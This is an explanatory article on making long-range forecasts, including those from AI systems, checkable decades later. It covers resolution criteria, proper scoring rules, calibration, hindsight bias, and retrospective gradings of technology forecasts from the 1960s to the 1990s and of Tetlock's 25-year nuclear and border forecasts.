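# Making AI-generated claims and forecasts checkable decades after they are made

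## What a claim needs if it is to be checked decades later

A long-range forecast is a claim about what will happen years or decades from now. Governments, companies and scientists have long made such forecasts, and AI systems now make them too. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists geopolitics, finance and scientific discovery among the subjects on which people ask for forecasts from large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose.

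The surest test of any forecast is to wait for the outcome. The time between making a forecast and the date on which somebody can settle it is called the horizon. With a horizon of thirty or fifty years, whoever settles the forecast will probably never have met the forecaster, and the AI system that produced it will probably have gone out of use. That person will have only the written record, so a good deal depends on what the forecaster writes down when making the forecast.

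### From a slogan to a forecast

Chatbots readily produce sentences like "AI will transform medicine by 2050." Nobody in 2050 could mark that sentence right or wrong. An enthusiast would point to whatever software hospitals then use, a sceptic would point to whatever doctors still do by hand, and neither would be misreading it. A checkable version might read as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

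> In the calendar year 2049, software will issue the results of at least half of all screening mammograms in England's public breast screening programme without any person having looked at the images. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists, or of its successor, will appoint three people to give the verdict by the end of 2051. They will base it on the programme's annual statistics or, if those do not give the figure, on an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen screening records. The forecast has a 35% probability of being correct.

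The revised forecast replaces "transform medicine" with an observable event, including a threshold (half) and a test for what counts as software doing the job (no person looks). It gives an exact date, because "by 2050" could mean before that year begins or before it ends, and the difference could decide whether the forecaster is right. It also specifies a data source and a fallback, named in advance in case the first source disappears. Together, these rules are the resolution criteria, which define the observations that will make the forecast count as right or wrong. A judge resolves the question by deciding the outcome under these criteria, or annuls it (closes it without an outcome) if nobody can apply them any more. The forecast also includes a probability, so that a reader in 2051 can tell whether the forecaster was confident or considered the event a long shot.

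A question this precise can miss much of what the slogan meant. AI could transform drug discovery and leave mammography unchanged, and a forecaster who said 95% would then do badly on this question despite being broadly right. Asking several narrow questions, each about a different part of medicine, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It also helps if the forecaster agrees at the outset that these questions represent the slogan, since otherwise anyone who does badly on them can say they were never the point.

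Some statements that are checked decades later are claims about the present or pledges rather than forecasts. "This patient's brain already shows the changes that lead to dementia" is a claim about the present. It is already true or false, but the evidence to settle it is missing, so the record has to preserve the original material, such as the scan or blood sample, for someone to examine later with better tools. "We will publish our diagnostic software's error rate every year until 2050" is a pledge. The company largely controls whether it is kept, so the verdict will concern its conduct more than its foresight. A pledge carries no probability, although an outsider may estimate how likely the company is to keep it. Some sentences could be either a pledge or a forecast. If a company announces that its product will halve diagnostic errors by 2050, the record should show whether that was a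 promise, because a company that breaks a promise has an obvious reason to redescribe it as a forecast that went wrong.

### What could prove it wrong

A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this idea famous, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper* gives two examples: a single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no search refutes "unicorns exist", since there may be one where nobody has looked. A forecast without a date is hard to refute for a similar reason, since the event may still be to come. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) observed that a claim that something will turn up can escape refutation for as long as its arrival "may be delayed beyond all bounds". A time limit makes the claim testable. Popper's account also gives a reason for having a judge. People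 can dispute any report of an observation, and then dispute the evidence for that report, so a test reaches a result only if they decide at some point to accept a report.

Probabilistic forecasts are harder to check, because a single event can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. If a forecast gives software a 35% chance of taking over mammography by 2049 and it does, the forecaster can fairly reply that things with a 35% chance often happen. Popper made the general point with a coin. A long run of heads is very improbable if the coin is fair, but its probability never falls to zero, so no finite number of tosses strictly contradicts the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Physicists still reject such hypotheses, and Popper argued that they can do so only because they have decided to treat highly improbable results as ruled out.

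A reader with enough old forecasts can make the same decision. Suppose an AI system gives 90% to each of twenty unrelated events and only ten happen. If 90% had been the right figure, a result that bad or worse would occur about once in 140,000 tries, so it would be unreasonable to keep trusting the system's probabilities. Readers still have to choose how unlikely a result must be before they reject the forecasts, and it is better to choose before the outcomes are known. The calculation also assumes that the events are unrelated. Twenty forecasts about hospital software in 2050 would not meet this assumption, because one law against unsupervised diagnosis could make most of them wrong.

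### Scoring a probability

Drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable forecasters throws away much of what the numbers can show. A score keeps more of it. The most common one comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters who knew how their employer would grade them would learn to play the grading system instead of studying the weather. Brier's remedy, in the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, is

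Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. (Brier's original version added the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, and anyone who compares old results with new ones has to halve the old.)

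The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. They write it as a reward. With the sign turned round, so that lower is again better, it is

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

The logarithmic score for the 90% forecast is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the event happens and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if it does not. This score differs most from the Brier score when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. A forecaster who gives 100% to something that does not happen gets a Brier score of 1 but a logarithmic score of infinity, which no later success can offset. Anyone who sets up a long-range record using the logarithmic score should therefore decide at the start how to handle forecasts of 0% or 100%.

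Both scores are proper: on average, a forecaster gets the best result only by stating the probability they believe. (Gneiting and Raftery call this strictly proper, and keep "proper" for rules under which some other answer may do equally well.) For the Brier score the proof is short. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the one they state. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
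= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p equals q.

A reasonable-looking rule can easily lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between p and the outcome, without the square. A forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery find a similar fault in the linear score, which rewards forecasters of a continuous quantity in direct proportion to the probability density they put on the value that occurs. This is a reason to fix the scoring rule in advance and write it into the record. A reader who finds "100%" in an old file, and doesn't know how the forecast was scored, cannot tell whether the forecaster was certain or was exaggerating to get a better score.

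An average score does not show what a forecaster is doing wrong. Checking calibration can reveal one kind of error, a mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things given a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Brier reported an early calibration check on 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters gave rain less than a 20% chance, it fell 7% of the time. When they gave it 80% or more, it fell only half the time. They could tell when rain was more likely, but their high probabilities were too high.

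Forecasts should also be compared with the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen in a defined set of cases. In a smaller example of Brier's, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on today's scale, while the actual forecasts did better, scoring about 0.10. Always quoting the base rate gives perfect calibration but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. For that reason, Gneiting and Raftery want forecasts to be as sharp as possible, meaning concentrated on particular outcomes, so long as they stay calibrated. The base rate for events in 2050 is open to argument. The mammogram forecast could be compared with all medical tasks that engineers have tried to automate, or only with those that involve reading images, and the two sets may give different base rates. A forecaster who relies on a base rate should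 therefore name the set of cases it comes from.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested the beliefs that AI models form from scientific evidence. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 5, had worse Brier scores than a constant answer of 50%. They could tell likelier claims from less likely ones better than chance, but the probabilities they assigned were poorly calibrated, and this was the main reason for their poor scores. Models that the researchers trained further to optimize proper scores beat the constant answer in every domain. Statisticians can split a Brier score into parts that measure calibration separately from the ability to tell likelier claims from less likely ones, but only if somebody has kept every individual probability.

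### Why memory cannot replace the record

Asking forecasters afterwards what they had thought may not be enough. Fischhoff and Beyth tested how well this works in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974, published as a journal article in 1975), a classic source on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had expected it. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States setting up a permanent mission in Peking without granting diplomatic recognition. Between two weeks and several months later, they asked the same students, without warning, to recall their figures and reconstruct any they had forgotten. After that, they asked which of the events the students believed had happened.

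For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. On the line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had given such an event 20% would remember giving it about 61%. Only 57% of students showed the reverse effect, remembering too low a figure for events that had not happened, which is little more than chance would produce. Fischhoff and Beyth thought that misremembering forecasts spoils learning. A person who said 30% and remembers 50% will prepare next time for events that look 50% likely, and the next event they rate at 30% will surprise them again.

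The groups were small, and many students missed the second session, though Fischhoff and Beyth posted them the questionnaire. Later work supports the general finding, with exceptions. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reproduced the bias with the memory design. For a different experiment by Fischhoff from 1975, in which people judged events after learning the result, the entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. Memory can also drift away from what happened. In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, a study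 of American voters, Kamala Harris's voters seem to have remembered being more hopeful about her chances than they were, and Donald Trump's voters more pessimistic about his. Since the error can run in either direction, no standard correction will recover the original number.

AI systems have a version of the same problem. Li and colleagues gave nine language models 477 forecasting questions, some whose answers were known before the models' training text ended and some whose answers came later. They told the models to use only what was known before 2023, but this closed only 48% of the gap in performance between the two groups of questions. *Hindcast* (2026), which proposes a way to replay old prediction markets, adds that the live web changes too, so a model that searches today does not find what it would have found then. Someone who had kept the old model and everything it could read might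 be able to run it again, but it is easier to write down the forecast when it is made.

### How records fail

Even a forecaster who stores the number can leave a record that is useless in thirty years. The common faults are these:

- The wording is vague, or was clear once and has stopped being so, an obstacle familiar to people who grade old technology forecasts.
- The data have gone. An agency stops publishing a series, or keeps its name and changes what it counts.
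- There is no stated probability, only "likely" or "may well", which nobody can score.
- Only some of the forecasts survive, usually the good ones. An AI system that makes a thousand well-calibrated forecasts at 10% will be right about a hundred times, and an archive of those hundred alone would look like prophecy.
- Nobody has the job of checking. By the time the date arrives the forecaster may have died or the company closed, and no one else has a reason to spend a week on the question.

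## Technology forecasts of the 1960s to 1980s, graded after 2000

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, makes forecasts of ten years or more when it decides what to fund. One of its researchers, Muehlhauser (2019), examined old forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* to find out how accurate such forecasts tend to be. He mainly found that the old forecasts are hard to learn from. Many were too vague to grade, and the clear ones often lacked data to check them against or any statement of confidence. The foundation had also paid for a large new grading, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), and he found its results hard to learn from too.

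### From 769 forecasts to 435

Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, led a team that went through 16 documents chosen by the foundation. Most dated from the 1960s to the 1980s, including a 1964 study by the think tank RAND, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and several United Nations projections. The team extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, considered 761 specific enough to check, and checked 435. For the rest, it lacked the time or good enough evidence of what had happened.

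To check a forecast, a researcher tried to establish whether and when the event had occurred, normally from two independent sources, and a senior analyst reviewed the result. The forecast succeeded if the event fell within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003, and fail if it came earlier, later or never.

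By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. The rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for horizons of 11 to 20 years, and 36% for longer ones. Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the rule allows a ten-year forecast a window of seven years and a 33-year forecast a window of almost 21, so longer forecasts could be off by more years and still count as successes.

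Mullins's estimate of how often blind guesses would succeed shows how much the window matters. It assumes that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. Guesses would succeed 21% of the time on average over horizons from 1 to 36 years, but the appendix gives 12% for a ten-year guess and 35% for a 33-year one. The real ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as ten-year guesses, and the forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded about as often as 33-year guesses. Muehlhauser did not find this model of guessing convincing, and it does overstate the success rate of guesses, because it assumes that every event eventually happens.

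Mullins also reported that all seven forecasting methods beat guessing, but the statistical test behind this claim could not show that. It started from the assumption that each method was at least as good as guessing, so it could only provide evidence that a method was worse. Forecasts based on expert opinion passed the test despite succeeding 17% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing, because 58 forecasts were too few to rule out bad luck.

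### Clear wording and vague wording

Muehlhauser took examples of good and bad wording from the spreadsheet behind Mullins's study. One forecast, made in 1972, was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Another, made in 1980, was that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. Each gives a quantity, a value and a year, so a reader can compare it with what happened. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which has the longest continuous record, carbon dioxide averaged about 370 parts per million in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The world's population was about 6.1 billion in 2000.

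Even these two forecasts lack an allowed margin of error and a probability. Read strictly, the carbon dioxide forecast was wrong, but under Mullins's rule any date from about 1992 to 2008 would count as correct. The carbon dioxide forecast also doesn't specify where the measurement should be made, which matters little here but could decide a closer case.

One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. It gives dates but no measure of reliability. To be checkable, it would have to state how many days ahead the weather forecasts look and how often they must be right. Another forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in operation between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser asks whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so each reading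 would make the forecast come true in a different decade. The word "central" also makes the forecast hard to grade, because the internet has no central store.

Mullins's team wrote a dictionary for interpreting vague words in the forecasts. "Several" meant four to ten, "soon" meant within five years, and "substantial" growth meant more than 30%. The team read "likely" and "probably" as "will happen", and did not count statements using "may" or "could" as forecasts. Such a dictionary helps graders agree, but they cannot use it to learn what someone at RAND meant in 1964. The team recorded at least a little interpretation for 78% of the forecasts it checked.

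Graders sometimes suspected that they had misunderstood a forecast. One from 1964 said that by 1984 the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka fits that description, but it had been in use since 1942, and the forecasters presumably knew about it. Mullins's list of extreme errors includes a 1964 forecast for 1984, apparently this one, whose event the team dated to 1942. It was counted as a failure with an error of 42 years, but more likely nobody could still tell what the forecasters had meant.

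### Clear forecasts with no matching data

A precisely worded forecast can still be hard to grade. In 1967 somebody forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the actual figure, but they differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older. Another forecast, made in 1980, was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000. The sources gave figures for other years, so the team had to estimate the number for 2000 from the trend. It also had to decide whether to include suburbs in a city's population, which changes the count.

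The categories used in a forecast can also disappear. At least 17 of the forecasts concerned gross national product, which had fallen out of use by the time the team checked them, and others concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union. The team relied on a single source for 15% of the checked forecasts, often because only one body collected the figures, as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization does for much of the world's farming.

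Well-established statistics can have gaps too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has monthly unemployment rates going back to 1948, but none for October 2025, because a government shutdown prevented it from carrying out the household survey on which the rate depends. A forecast of unemployment for that month therefore can't be checked against an official figure, unless it included a fallback such as "or, failing that, the following month".

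### How the grading affects the score

The firm that employed Mullins had earlier graded technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. These rates also depend on the 30% rule. The forecasts Mullins checked all had horizons of ten years or more, and 37% of those about technology succeeded. That is more than twice the 14% in the 2013 paper, although much the same team applied the same rule. The main difference seems to be which documents they used.

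Fye and colleagues also found that expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. Grading that ignores dates will therefore favour expert opinion.

Other researchers have asked a panel to grade the forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 was "Bingo" and 5 was "What?". As Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 met that standard,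 including about 80% of those in computing and communication.

The eight judges differed widely over how many of the forecasts had come true. They agreed most on plain statements, such as that satellites would broadcast directly to people's homes, and least on ambiguous ones. One ambiguous forecast was of "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which almost any new exercise class could satisfy.

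*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest scores, for forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements from five sources, including a novel, after removing any that were too vague, such as "growing role of information". Ten senior Army scientists then gave a score between 0 and 1 to each statement they felt qualified to judge. A technology counted as available if any country had a tested prototype, had put it on sale or was using it, even experimentally. It did not have to be widely adopted.

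The 81 statements received an average mark of 0.76. Kott and Perconti report that 81% of them were at least half right. Counting the half-right ones as wrong would lower that share to 73%. They also report that 89% of the statements pointed to a line of research that had made progress and was still active.

Kott and Perconti treated hedged forecasts in the opposite way from Mullins. Mullins's dictionary would have excluded, as a non-forecast, a sentence saying that a technology might possibly be available by 2020 if research went well. Kott and Perconti changed such sentences to say that the technology would be available by 2020. This rewording could help or hurt the author, depending on what happened, but either way the grade doesn't reflect what the author said.

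Graders can also leave out vague forecasts before they start counting. Mullins's team rejected only eight of 769 forecasts as impossible to assess, but that count excludes forecasts that never entered the database. According to the team's notes on a 1976 NASA forecast of space technology, the team left out most of the document's forecasts, many because they were non-specific or used words like "may" and "could". A hit rate based on the rest measures the accuracy of NASA's firmest statements, not of the whole document that readers in 1976 had to use.

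In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) tried to avoid a different kind of selection, in which forecasters are remembered because they happened to be right. He commissioned the research firm Arb to grade predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction. Arb searched about a third of that non-fiction and marked hundreds of predictions as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time.

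Arb published its grades item by item, so readers can see how much judgement they involved. It marked as right a 1986 remark that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, while noting that it was "almost too vague to mean anything". It also marked as right a prediction that space exploration would make no tangible progress between 1973 and 1993, although spacecraft first reached Uranus and Neptune in those years. Arb supplied dates where Clarke gave none. In the 1960s, Clarke wrote that "the time will certainly come" when surgeons operate on patients a world away. This prediction was wrong with the date Arb supplied, 1997, but without a date it could never have been proved wrong.

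In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer has since repeated a small part of this work, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The models gave the same score as Arb on seven of the ten predictions that could be matched, and were generally harsher, even after Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring them closer to Arb. The number of predictions extracted from the same article also varied between runs, from 6 to 17 for GPT-4o and from 12 to 17 for o1, so the total needed to calculate a hit rate was not stable.

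### From hit rates to accuracy

Readers have good reasons, besides the grading problems, not to treat a figure from these studies, such as 35% or 76%, as the chance that a long-range forecast is right.

Most of the forecasters never said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at odds between five to one against and five to one on, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on the main list a probability above 83%. If they had given all 100 items 90% and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%. But this score depends on inferring a probability from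 their prose, and Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

A high score may also mean that the forecasts were easy. Anyone can correctly forecast that there will be more than 5 billion people in ten years. Karnofsky thought many of Heinlein's successes were obvious, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel. Arb tried to allow for this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. But the people who made these ratings in 2022 already knew the outcomes, so hindsight bias may have made some predictions look easier than they were.

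A baseline forecast made in 1967 would help more. Someone could have asked a few hundred educated people about Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, or extended existing trends to 2000. Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to trends already visible in 1967, as machines became more capable and cheaper. Simple extrapolation might therefore have done as well as Kahn and Wiener, but nobody recorded such a baseline, and one reconstructed today would suffer from hindsight.

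Kott and Perconti mention one exercise, from 1981, whose results can be roughly compared with chance. Participants considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is mildly impressive. Mullins analysed no forecasts that something would not happen, so that set can't be used to test whether forecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not. Kott and Perconti acknowledge a related gap in their own study, which did not count technologies that arrived but that nobody had predicted.

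Muehlhauser adds that forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent old exercises ever checked the results, and in many of them he found no concrete plan to do so. He thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasts came closest to avoiding these faults, partly because Tetlock fixed the possible answers in advance and so knew how often a random guess would be right.

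## Political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022

Most of Tetlock's questions about politics looked one to five years ahead, but in 1988 and 1997 he also asked small groups of forecasters about the next 25 years and kept the probabilities they wrote down. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last of them came due in 2022. Such studies are rare because, as Muehlhauser found, people who make long-range forecasts seldom put a number on their confidence.

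Tetlock asked the long-range questions as a sideline, since few people expected anyone to show skill 25 years ahead. The article scoring the forecasts might not exist without prodding from Muehlhauser, who is thanked for it in the acknowledgements.

### The forecasters and their questions

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In 1988, people counted as nuclear experts if they agreed that they had spent a good part of their career on nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. Four people qualified. In 1997, the forecasters rated their own expertise on a five-point scale and were supposed to choose the top two ratings only if they had written on the subject. Eleven qualified as nuclear experts and nine as experts on borders, and a person could qualify as both. The others were highly educated generalists, who are harder for experts to outperform than the general public.

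For the nuclear question, forecasters estimated how likely each country on a list was to "officially declare itself in possession of nuclear weapons", backed by "at least one verifiable test explosion", within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether certain borders would change over the same periods. One version of the border question covered secession, in which a movement takes control of territory, and the other covered changes between states by force or negotiation. Both versions required recognition by at least one other state. In a separate 1997 question, forecasters judged whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, not counting a warning shot, within 10, 25, 50 or 100 years.

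Tetlock picked the countries by hand to get questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial. For the nuclear questions, he chose countries with a past or present weapons programme, or an obvious ability to start one, and left out places like Iceland. For the border questions, he chose disputes and separatist movements that an attentive newspaper reader could imagine reaching a crisis. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%).

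Those five nuclear events involve only three countries. Pakistan and North Korea each count twice, because Tetlock asked about them in both years, and India counts once. Pakistan tested its weapons in May 1998 in response to India's tests earlier that month. A forecaster with sound or lucky views on South Asia and North Korea would have got every nuclear "yes" right.

### Splitting the Brier score

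The Brier score combines two abilities, and Tetlock and colleagues separated them as follows:

Brier score = calibration + refinement

calibration = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

refinement = (1/N) Σ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

N is the number of forecasts. The sums run over the possible answers, which in this study were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, up to 1. For each answer fₖ, nₖ is the number of times the forecaster gave it, and oₖ is the share of those events that happened. Lower values are better for both parts.

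Suppose a forecaster gives 80 events a 10% chance and 20 events a 60% chance. Of the first group, 4 happen (5%), and of the second, 14 happen (70%). The calibration part of the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.004. The refinement part is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.080, for a total of 0.084. The stated probabilities were slightly off, but nearly all the error comes from refinement, because each group still mixes events that happened with events that didn't. Giving every event the base rate of 18% would have produced perfect calibration but a worse refinement score of 0.148. Refinement therefore measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

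### Who did better, and at what

The average Brier scores were:

| Subject | Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| | Always the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| | Nuclear experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders | Always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| | Always the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
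| | Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Border experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Across all three horizons, the nuclear experts had an average score of 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057, where lower is better. Almost all of the experts' advantage came from refinement (0.032 against 0.054), since the two groups' calibration scores were nearly the same (0.002 and 0.003). The experts had given an average probability of 72% to the 25-year nuclear events that happened, compared with 52% from the other forecasters. For events that did not happen, the experts had given an average of 9% and the others 13%.

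Expertise didn't help with forecasts about borders. The experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily produce. Poast suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that outsiders miss the technical obstacles to building a bomb, whereas a border dispute takes less specialised knowledge to follow. That is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results, and two topics are too few to test it.

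The base-rate forecast in the table is hard to beat because it uses the frequencies for 1988 to 2022, which nobody knew when the forecasts began. The nuclear experts still had half its error at 25 years. At five years they only tied with the "no change" forecast, since just one of the 42 nuclear questions had resolved yes by then.

Forecast error grew with the horizon by 0.005 a year for borders and 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons. Some growth is expected, because more happens in 25 years than in five. The base-rate forecast's error rose by about 0.08 on both subjects. The border forecasters' error rose by 0.09, so their lead over the base rate shrank slightly. The nuclear experts' error rose by only 0.03, so their lead widened.

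Some impressive figures come from small samples. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, that a government that acted whenever a nuclear expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would catch 82% of the events, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. But the only five-year event was Pakistan's, in the 1997 round, and the 82% means that nine of the eleven experts who judged it gave a forecast of at least 30%. The significance tests have a similar weakness because they treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate results, although Pakistan appears in six of them and each 25-year period contains the shorter ones.

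Tetlock and colleagues repeat the comparison on hard cases only, to answer the objection that the experts' lead came from easy countries such as Sweden. The experts still won when the hard cases were just the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons. That result proves little, because when every event happened, whoever gave higher probabilities wins automatically. Adding Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which did not acquire nuclear weapons, makes the test fairer, and the experts won that too.

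### What the zeros concealed

The eleven-point scale had no values between 0 and 0.1. Some forecasters complained, and Tetlock told them to write zero for anything closer to zero than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of all judgments were zeros, and nobody can now tell whether a given zero meant 4% or one in a million.

This matters little for the Brier score. Someone who believed 4% and wrote zero would score 1 instead of 0.92 if the event happened, and 0 instead of 0.0016 if it didn't. But the logarithmic score can give infinite penalties to forecasts of 0 and 1, so Tetlock and colleagues changed every 0 to 0.01 and every 1 to 0.99. The penalty for giving zero to an event that happened became −ln 0.01, or 4.61. It would have been 6.91 if they had chosen 0.001, and 3.00 if they had chosen 0.05. If the forecasters had written the probabilities they believed, the penalty would have been 3.22 for the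 one who believed 4% and 13.8 for the one who believed one in a million.

The effect of this choice on the results depends on how many forecasts of zero were for events that happened. Of the nuclear experts' 876 forecasts, 18 gave such events a probability below 50%, so at most 18 could have been zeros for events that happened. In the worst case for the experts, all 18 were zeros and the other forecasters had none. Changing the replacement value to 0.001 would then raise the experts' average logarithmic score from 0.12 to about 0.17, while the others' score would stay close to 0.18, leaving the experts narrowly ahead.

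The border results are less secure. The average scores were 0.34 for experts and 0.33 for the others. If zeros given to events that happened made up 1% of a group's answers, scoring them as 0.001 would add about 0.023 to that group's score, more than twice the gap between the groups. Which group scored better could therefore depend on the value substituted for zeros, which neither group chose.

The value substituted for forecasts of 0, chosen 25 years after the experts answered, matters most for nuclear war. Their ten-year forecasts of one averaged 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On this scale, that means about half of them wrote 0 and the rest wrote 0.1. Had a nuclear war broken out by 2007, their average logarithmic score for that forecast would have been about 3.5. Replacing the zeros with 0.001 instead would have made it 4.6, and with 0.05 about 2.6.

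A scale that accepted any number would have avoided the problem. Rounding makes ordinary forecasts less accurate too. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions of probability, and accuracy consistently fell. For future studies, Tetlock and colleagues favour asking first whether an event will ever happen, and then by which dates it becomes 25%, 50%, 75% or 99% likely to have happened. A forecaster can then express a very small risk for the next decade by giving a distant date.

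### How small risks add up

A probability means little without the period it covers. If the chance of an event in one year is f, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − f. The chance of getting through T years is (1 − f)ᵀ, provided that f stays the same and one year's luck doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one event is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly risks would incorrectly give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%. If a file records only "nuclear war: 1%", a reader could misjudge the risk over a century by a factor of 63, because the forecaster may have meant 1% per year or 1% per century.

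They used the formula to check whether each forecaster's answers were consistent. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening within five years should, if the risk is steady, give it 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. If that person instead wrote 50% and 80%, the answers would differ from the formula's by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Across all forecasters, the average difference was 8 points from the formula and 10 from simple addition, so their forecasts were slightly closer to compounding. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula. Most people whose shortest-range forecast was above zero raised their forecasts too little for longer periods.

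The zeros weaken this test as well. A five-year zero stays zero at every later date whether a forecaster compounds or adds, so those answers can't show which method the forecaster used. A 4% chance over five years compounds to 18% over 25, so a forecaster who wrote 0 and then 0.2 may have been rounding consistent estimates.

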